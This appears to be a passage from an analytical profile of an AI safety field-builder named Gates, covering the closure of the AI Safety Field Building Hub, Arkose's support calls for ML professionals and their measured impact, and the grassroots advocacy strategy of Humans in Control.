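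After the survey, eight of the 28 seemed interested in alignment, two of them highly. Two others seemed "actively aggravated". Gates wrote that "this ratio is not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. Because the pilot was small, the true share of people whom the survey would annoy could be from about 1% to 24%. That range matters because Gates had hoped to send the survey to many more people and had warned about bad outreach. Gates reported only how interested people were afterwards, so some of the eight may have been interested already.

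### Why the Hub closed

On October 31, 2022, Gates was still inviting people to apply. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the next day Gates stopped hiring and turned to finishing existing projects. The Hub had some other money, from Stanford, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to effective altruist projects. The Hub closed at the start of February 2023.

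In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates says they failed at two of the Hub's main aims: taking on projects that other people suggested and mentoring newcomers. Gates seldom liked the suggested projects more than their own ideas, was already busy, and knew few people they would happily hand a large project to. They matched only one or two suggestions with someone ready to carry them out. Gates also found hiring, evaluating and training people stressful, and preferred working with a few colleagues who already thought much like them.

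The Hub closed when it did because it lost its funding, but that does not explain why it missed these aims. Gates had found field-building draining and had been changing how they worked even before FTX collapsed. A hub that offers projects and mentorship needs someone who enjoys managing newcomers, and Gates had learned that they did not enjoy this. They were more productive doing the work themselves with a small team, which is how the Hub produced the interview website, the analysis and the reading survey.

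Gates also admitted that they had not done a proper impact assessment, and joked that they were "basically too lazy". They said it should measure how many people became interested enough to do alignment research and would not have done so otherwise. The follow-up to the interviews and the pilot survey did not measure this, and Gates described much of the work as preliminary.

### Arkose and its calls

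2023 is a better date for Arkose's founding than the 2022 given on some wikis. In the February 2023 retrospective, Arkose is only the probable name of an organization that Gates might start if they found funding. They planned to take a two-to-five-month break, try other kinds of work and then decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, lists a grant of $683,000 to Arkose in its first funding round of 2023. Arkose's count of its calls starts in December 2023.

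Gates had expected the new organization to run surveys, and perhaps interviews. Instead, Arkose mainly offered free one-on-one calls to professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers who knew machine learning but were fairly new to AI safety. It turned away people without machine learning experience. At its public launch, its staff were Gates, Zach Thomas and Audra Zook. In early 2024, Gates advertised for a specialist to hold calls, at a salary of $75,000 to $95,000.

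Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* promised advice suited to each person's situation. Staff could suggest safety papers in the caller's own area, point out grants and jobs, and introduce possible mentors or collaborators. This was close to Gates's conclusion from the interviews that researchers need a concrete project near their existing work. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Arkose offered to check on people's progress afterwards, and 114 people set goals. It also had a list of 41 experts it could introduce people to.

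About three in five calls came from cold emails to authors at the three big conferences. Arkose estimated on the crowdfunding site Manifund that 46% of these people had known nothing about AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments, so staff began by explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous. They often stressed to academics that AI safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and grants to apply for. The other callers applied on their own or came through organizations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They usually knew more and needed specific next steps.

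Several people praised their calls with Gates in testimonials on Arkose's website. Salman Mohammadi, an AI research engineer, said the advice suited people in mid-career or later, for whom the usual routes into safety research may not work. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, had already realized that his research resembled alignment work, and credited Gates with introducing him to the community and its funding. Arkose chose these quotations, so they don't represent everyone, but they show how a short conversation could help someone already interested.

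In 2024, Victoria Brook succeeded Gates as executive director. Gates became president, an advisory role, and moved to FAR.AI. Arkose had held 161 calls when it announced the change, so roughly half of its calls came later, and Brook and the rest of Arkose deserve the credit for those.

### How much the calls helped

Arkose reported in its closing notice that it had spoken with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback immediately after their first call, 78%, or about 126 people, said that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The share of all participants whom the call helped could be between 41% and 89%, depending on how many of those who gave no feedback it helped. It is likely to be below 78%, because people who found the call useful were probably more willing to give feedback.

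Most of the reported benefits were modest. When Arkose published more detailed results in 2024, it had answers from 86 people:

| Expected effect of the call | People | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months' acceleration | 53 | 61.6% |
| 3 to 12 months' acceleration | 12 | 13.9% |
| A significant change of trajectory | 3 | 3.5% |

These answers are people's predictions of how much the call would change their involvement, and Arkose asked for them right after a friendly conversation with someone who wanted it to. Three months' acceleration has a clear meaning for a professor who already planned to start a safety project, and Arkose considered one to three months a great outcome for someone that senior. The same answer is harder to interpret from someone who had not heard of AI safety before that day and had no plans to accelerate. That person may have meant only that they were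 now more interested.

Arkose also sent people a form six months later, and said their answers showed they had taken a variety of concrete steps. This is better evidence, since people can report what they have done more reliably than what they will do. But when a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research, it cited privacy as a reason not to share specific successes. Even a full list would not have shown how many people would have taken the same steps without a call. As with the interviews, randomly delaying some calls would have helped to estimate this.

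The 2.3% response rate is less discouraging when compared with that of Gates's earlier interview invitations, which offered payment and still usually got replies from fewer than 5% of recipients. It is unclear what Arkose counted as a response. It said it contacted 200 to 500 people a week, which over about 80 weeks would make 16,000 to 40,000 invitations and, at that rate, at least 370 responses. Only 179 calls came from these emails, so either Arkose sent fewer invitations for part of that time or many of the people who responded never had a call. The figures also can't settle Gates's worry about harm, because people who ignored the email gave no sign of whether it had annoyed them.

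### The funding appeal

Arkose (2025) warned in May that it might close within weeks and asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would keep it going for a year. Several funders had said that it fell just short of their funding bar. Its Manifund page would collect donations only if they reached the full amount. One person expressed interest in giving $8,000 if Arkose got close to that amount, but it did not, and on June 23 it announced that it was closing.

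Arkose expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls that year. It had previously reached about 200 people a year, so meeting the forecast would have required a team of the same size to work one and a half to four times as fast. A funder might reasonably have doubted the forecast.

The calls so far were not very expensive if they worked as well as people said. If the 2023 grant paid for everything, Arkose spent at most about $2,200 for each person it spoke with, or $5,400 for each person who reported a benefit. Whether that is good value depends almost entirely on how many of these people went on to do useful research they would not otherwise have done.

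Arkose said it had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and some minor ones, and had received very little feedback, often none. It guessed that funders worried about poor outreach putting off senior people, the danger Gates had described in 2022, but stressed that this was only a guess. One commenter thought Arkose had been doing good work that nobody else was doing, and regretted that funders had not explained more. The funders may have had good reasons, but without hearing them, anyone who wants to try something similar can't tell whether to change the method, the audience or the evidence.

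Less than a year later, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, argued that far more people should do this kind of work. The grantmaker, whose team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, uses "capacity-building" to mean much the same thing as field-building. The basic argument is that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may achieve more than spending the same time on research. This is true only if such persuasion is reasonably easy, and the grantmaker offers a survey as evidence that it is.

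In 2023, the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% included in their top four influences at least one program or organization that the team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). The grantmaker acknowledges that the team found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and that respondents may have had its grants in mind when they answered. The survey also left out people whom these programs had failed to recruit or had put off.

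This evidence supports Arkose's general approach better than its choice of audience. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalled a call with 80,000 Hours that made him less perfectionist about his plans and put him in touch with people in the field. Arkose offered much the same, but Nanda was then an undergraduate, and the most common influence in the survey was university groups. The grantmaker does want more programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it suspects that in-person events are especially good at getting people to take a career change seriously, and Arkose's calls were remote and usually happened only once.

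The grantmaker does not discuss Arkose, so the article doesn't explain why funders turned it down. A general shortage of money is an unlikely reason, since $200,000 is about 0.13% of what this one team gave away in 2025. The grantmaker accepts that capacity-building can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, but believes the benefits of past work have probably far outweighed such harms.

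## FAR.AI and Humans in Control

Gates joined FAR.AI in 2024, as Victoria Brook took over Arkose. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that looks for ways to make advanced AI trustworthy and secure and tries to get them adopted. Its researchers develop solutions to technical safety problems and test the best ones on models nearly as large as those of the leading companies. It also tests companies' models before release, advises governments, and builds the field through events and grants.

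Gates joined FAR.AI as Head of Community, according to the announcement of their move, and later became Head of Content. The April 2024 date on The Org is therefore probably when they started at FAR.AI, not when they took the second title. As Head of Content, Gates led the programming for FAR.AI's events and worked with partners to develop specialized workshops. This was still field-building, but Gates now brought people together instead of advising them one at a time, and no longer had to run a whole organization. Their contribution is hard to isolate because speakers, partners and other staff all shape an event. Gates founded Humans in Control around January 2026 and probably left FAR.AI then, since they went on to do grassroots advocacy full-time.

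### How Humans in Control works

Gates's earlier projects sought people who already did safety research or might do it. Humans in Control aims to recruit the public, especially students, parents and people in smaller cities or rural areas. On its charity's donation page, the group calls itself a nonpartisan movement to protect families and future generations from "unchecked AI". Gates and Jon Warnow, who announced the group on LessWrong after Warnow took over in August, call it "cross-partisan", which fits its aim of recruiting from both parties and questioning both parties' candidates.

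Humans in Control has three ground rules:

1. AI should help people rather than replace them.
2. Companies and governments should answer for the harm they cause.
3. Nobody should build AI that people cannot control.

Someone who has never thought about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could accept the first two. The first is so broad that a union organizer and a software executive might both sign it. That breadth makes recruiting easier but leaves volunteers without a specific request to make of politicians.

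The group uses what organizers call a "snowflake" model. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, and each leader then recruits and runs a team. If one organizer trained ten leaders and each of them built a team of ten, a single salary would support 110 volunteers. The volunteers give presentations in their communities, start local and campus chapters, and help with research, data and media. The model depends on leaders staying for years and on their teams doing something besides recruiting. In 2022 Gates warned about community builders who recruit only more community builders, and Humans in Control runs the same risk because it has so far mostly found volunteers and trained them to lead. It plans for the teams to shift their attention to candidates as the 2028 presidential campaigns develop.

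That plan is why the group has two legal arms, since US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. The charity, a 501(c)(3), pays for public education, training, chapters and presentations, and gifts to it are tax-deductible. The other arm, a 501(c)(4), is a nonprofit that can do some political work, and it pays for the group's dealings with candidates. Gifts to it are not deductible, but Gates and Warnow described them as especially useful at the time. Humans in Control has a separate donation page for "Humans in Control Action", which is presumably this second arm.

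The group takes money from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, but not from the companies' founders or top executives. This keeps the companies' leaders from funding their own critics, but the group could still come to depend on people whose wealth rises with the companies' value.

Humans in Control focuses on states that are likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, and runs a remote program for people elsewhere. President Trump cannot run for a third term, so both parties will probably have contested primaries. Candidates in the early states spend months meeting voters at in-person events, where volunteers can ask what they would do about AI. Gates and Warnow think this works best while candidates are still deciding where they stand. They want to make the winner more likely to take meaningful executive action on AI safeguards in early 2029.

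### The case for organizing voters

Gates and Warnow expect AI to bring substantial benefits, but they don't expect companies' voluntary safeguards to be enough to protect against the most serious risks. They describe a race to develop AI that even its creators are unsure they can control. A company or country that slows down alone may let a competitor take the lead, so governments have to act, and eventually they have to do so together.

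None of the weaknesses that Humans in Control lists is an objection to this first step. The closest is that politics or technology may develop differently from what the group expects. The group replies that trained leaders and local relationships would still be useful because it can redirect them. This is a good answer if the group has picked the wrong policy or candidate, but a weaker one if it has picked the wrong year. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote in November that the window for slowing AI down is "likely short", and a strategy that aims at early 2029 needs it to stay open for more than two years. Humans in Control also supports attempts to get safeguards from Congress and the current administration, but it chose its states and timetable with the next president in mind.

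The second step is that political will is the main thing missing. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an 80,000 Hours article, that the US government could easily stop a race toward superintelligence if doing so were its top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue such systems, and the hardware comes from a handful of factories and sits in enormous buildings at known locations. He adds that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe the pace of AI is dangerous, but that the issue doesn't yet matter enough to them.

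If that is right, Humans in Control has to change people's priorities more than their opinions, which is harder to do with a presentation. Someone can agree with everything in it and still vote based on housing costs. Wiblin expects future AI incidents to suddenly make people more worried. A group with trained volunteers in many towns could make good use of such a moment, though much of the persuasion would have come from the incident.

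Humans in Control acknowledges that people may care about AI's current harms but not want to organize around Gates's concern, the loss of control over future systems. It responds by connecting the two, so that a conversation about child safety, job loss or surveillance also covers catastrophic risk. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

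The article also reports the views of Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular AI safety movement at all. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will eventually drop existential risk, and that demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centers, don't necessarily make good policy. In his view, AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy disagrees. He works on building a left-wing coalition at Humans First, a separate organization from Humans in Control. He replies that Congress is bound to deal with AI, that the groups that have organized by then will shape the law, and that it will leave out the concerns of people who stay out of politics.

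McCoy is probably right that Congress won't wait for the experts to feel ready. But Leicht worries about what the organized public will ask for, and getting more people to show up doesn't resolve that. Humans in Control lists a similar problem, that its volunteers could campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks it cares about. It relies on training, volunteer agreements and clear core messages to prevent this, but it also wants teams that can carry on without close direction from staff. The more independent a team becomes, the less the staff can do if its members decide that the local data center matters more.

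The third step is that organized voters can supply the missing political will. Gates and Warnow concede that in-person organizing may grow too slowly to matter in 2028. They hope to compensate by running remote programs and working in early-voting states, where even a modest effort can attract a lot of attention. That is a sensible use of limited staff, and it means a few dozen reliable people in the right state could help the group more than thousands of names on a national list.

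They also concede that the group may not win trust across party lines. They report that its language about commonsense rules, accountability and protecting families has appealed to people of different politics, but they give no figures and admit that their team needs to become more politically diverse. Other campaigns have found it hard to reach beyond the usual supporters. Transformer describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Yet the Seismic poll found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. By seeking out parents and small-town residents, the group is trying to reach people whom earlier protests did not draw. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, recommends a similar approach, in which ordinary people talk to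 their own communities.

So far, Humans in Control has formed volunteer teams and given presentations in several states. Gates and Warnow say this shows that people are willing to take part, but they also say it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay, take on real responsibility and build lasting teams. The group planned a larger trial for Saturday, November 14, when volunteers across the country were to give a presentation on AI risks called "AI Reality Check". The number of events would be a fair measure of the group's reach in a day, but a better measure of the snowflake model would be how many hosts are still leading a team a year later.

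The group's list of dangers does not include violence by people who fear AI. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted on the public Discord server of PauseAI, another campaign group, which condemned the attack. Any organization that warns large numbers of people that AI could be catastrophic has to consider how the angriest will react. Transformer argues that organizing makes violence less likely because it gives frustrated people something constructive to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have feared. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since many people who fear AI think they have only a few years.

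The last step in Humans in Control's plan is a verifiable international agreement under which no company or country could develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that it can be controlled. Gates and Warnow say that grassroots pressure can't achieve this alone, and that it would also take policy development, ways of checking that countries comply, capable officials and diplomacy. They present their group as one part of that larger effort.

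This answer is honest, but it leaves the group's contribution hard to judge. A president who won after promising AI safeguards could still fail to reach a deal with China. Wiblin thinks a treaty would be far easier if China also came to see the race as unacceptably dangerous. If it did not, he suggests that the US could try technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. Transformer is more pessimistic and considers a treaty relatively unattainable, because the Trump administration has damaged American influence abroad and AI companies have so much money to spend. It sees more hope in direct pressure on the companies from customers, workers, investors and voters. Volunteers trained to question candidates could help with some of that, but it would be a different campaign from the one Gates and Warnow describe.

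### The change of leadership and Gates's position in late 2026

Gates led Humans in Control for about seven months. When Warnow became executive director on August 10, 2026, the group said its main task was now to build and manage a grassroots organization over several years, and that he had much more experience doing this. Warnow co-founded the climate group 350.org, helped organize the People's Climate March, and has worked for congressional and presidential candidates. He found Humans in Control after becoming concerned about advanced AI, and worked closely with Gates and the team before taking over. The group's mission and core strategy stayed the same.

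The explanation is believable, both because of Warnow's record and because Gates had disliked managing newcomers at the Hub, which is most of the work in a snowflake organization. Gates was to keep supporting the group while looking for a role that better suited their strengths.

By late November they seem to have found one. In their post of November 25, Gates refers to full-time grassroots advocacy as something they had done previously, and adds that the views in the post are not those of "their employer", without naming it. The post is mainly a survey of grassroots AI safety organizations, which Gates compiled with an anonymous co-author. Most of the organizations wrote their own entries, and nobody independently verified the claims.

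Gates thinks grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given how urgent it is and how much it could achieve. They think charities and political advocacy groups are both short of money, and that new funding would make a difference within weeks rather than months. They also argue that a shortage of money changes how an organization behaves, because people used to scarcity may hold back from ambitious projects even when they have a chance to carry them out.

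Gates says that many of these views are lightly held, and they founded one of these organizations and clearly sympathize with the rest. The argument about scarcity is plausible but hard to test, because when a small group has achieved little, a funder can't easily tell whether it lacked money or whether more money would have made no difference. Giving grants in stages, with a larger one for groups that keep their volunteers and use the first one well, would help funders tell which is true. But this takes time, and Gates thinks there isn't much of it.

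In a comment on the post, Gates shared an entry from Evitable, an organization that wants an immediate and indefinite moratorium on AI and lists Humans in Control among the groups it has worked with. Evitable is trying to raise at least $2 million for 2027 and says it could use $10 million in the next year, 50 times what Arkose had asked for in its final appeal. Gates had left Evitable out of the survey because they regard it as mainly a communications group, and said they would love someone to write a similar survey of such groups.
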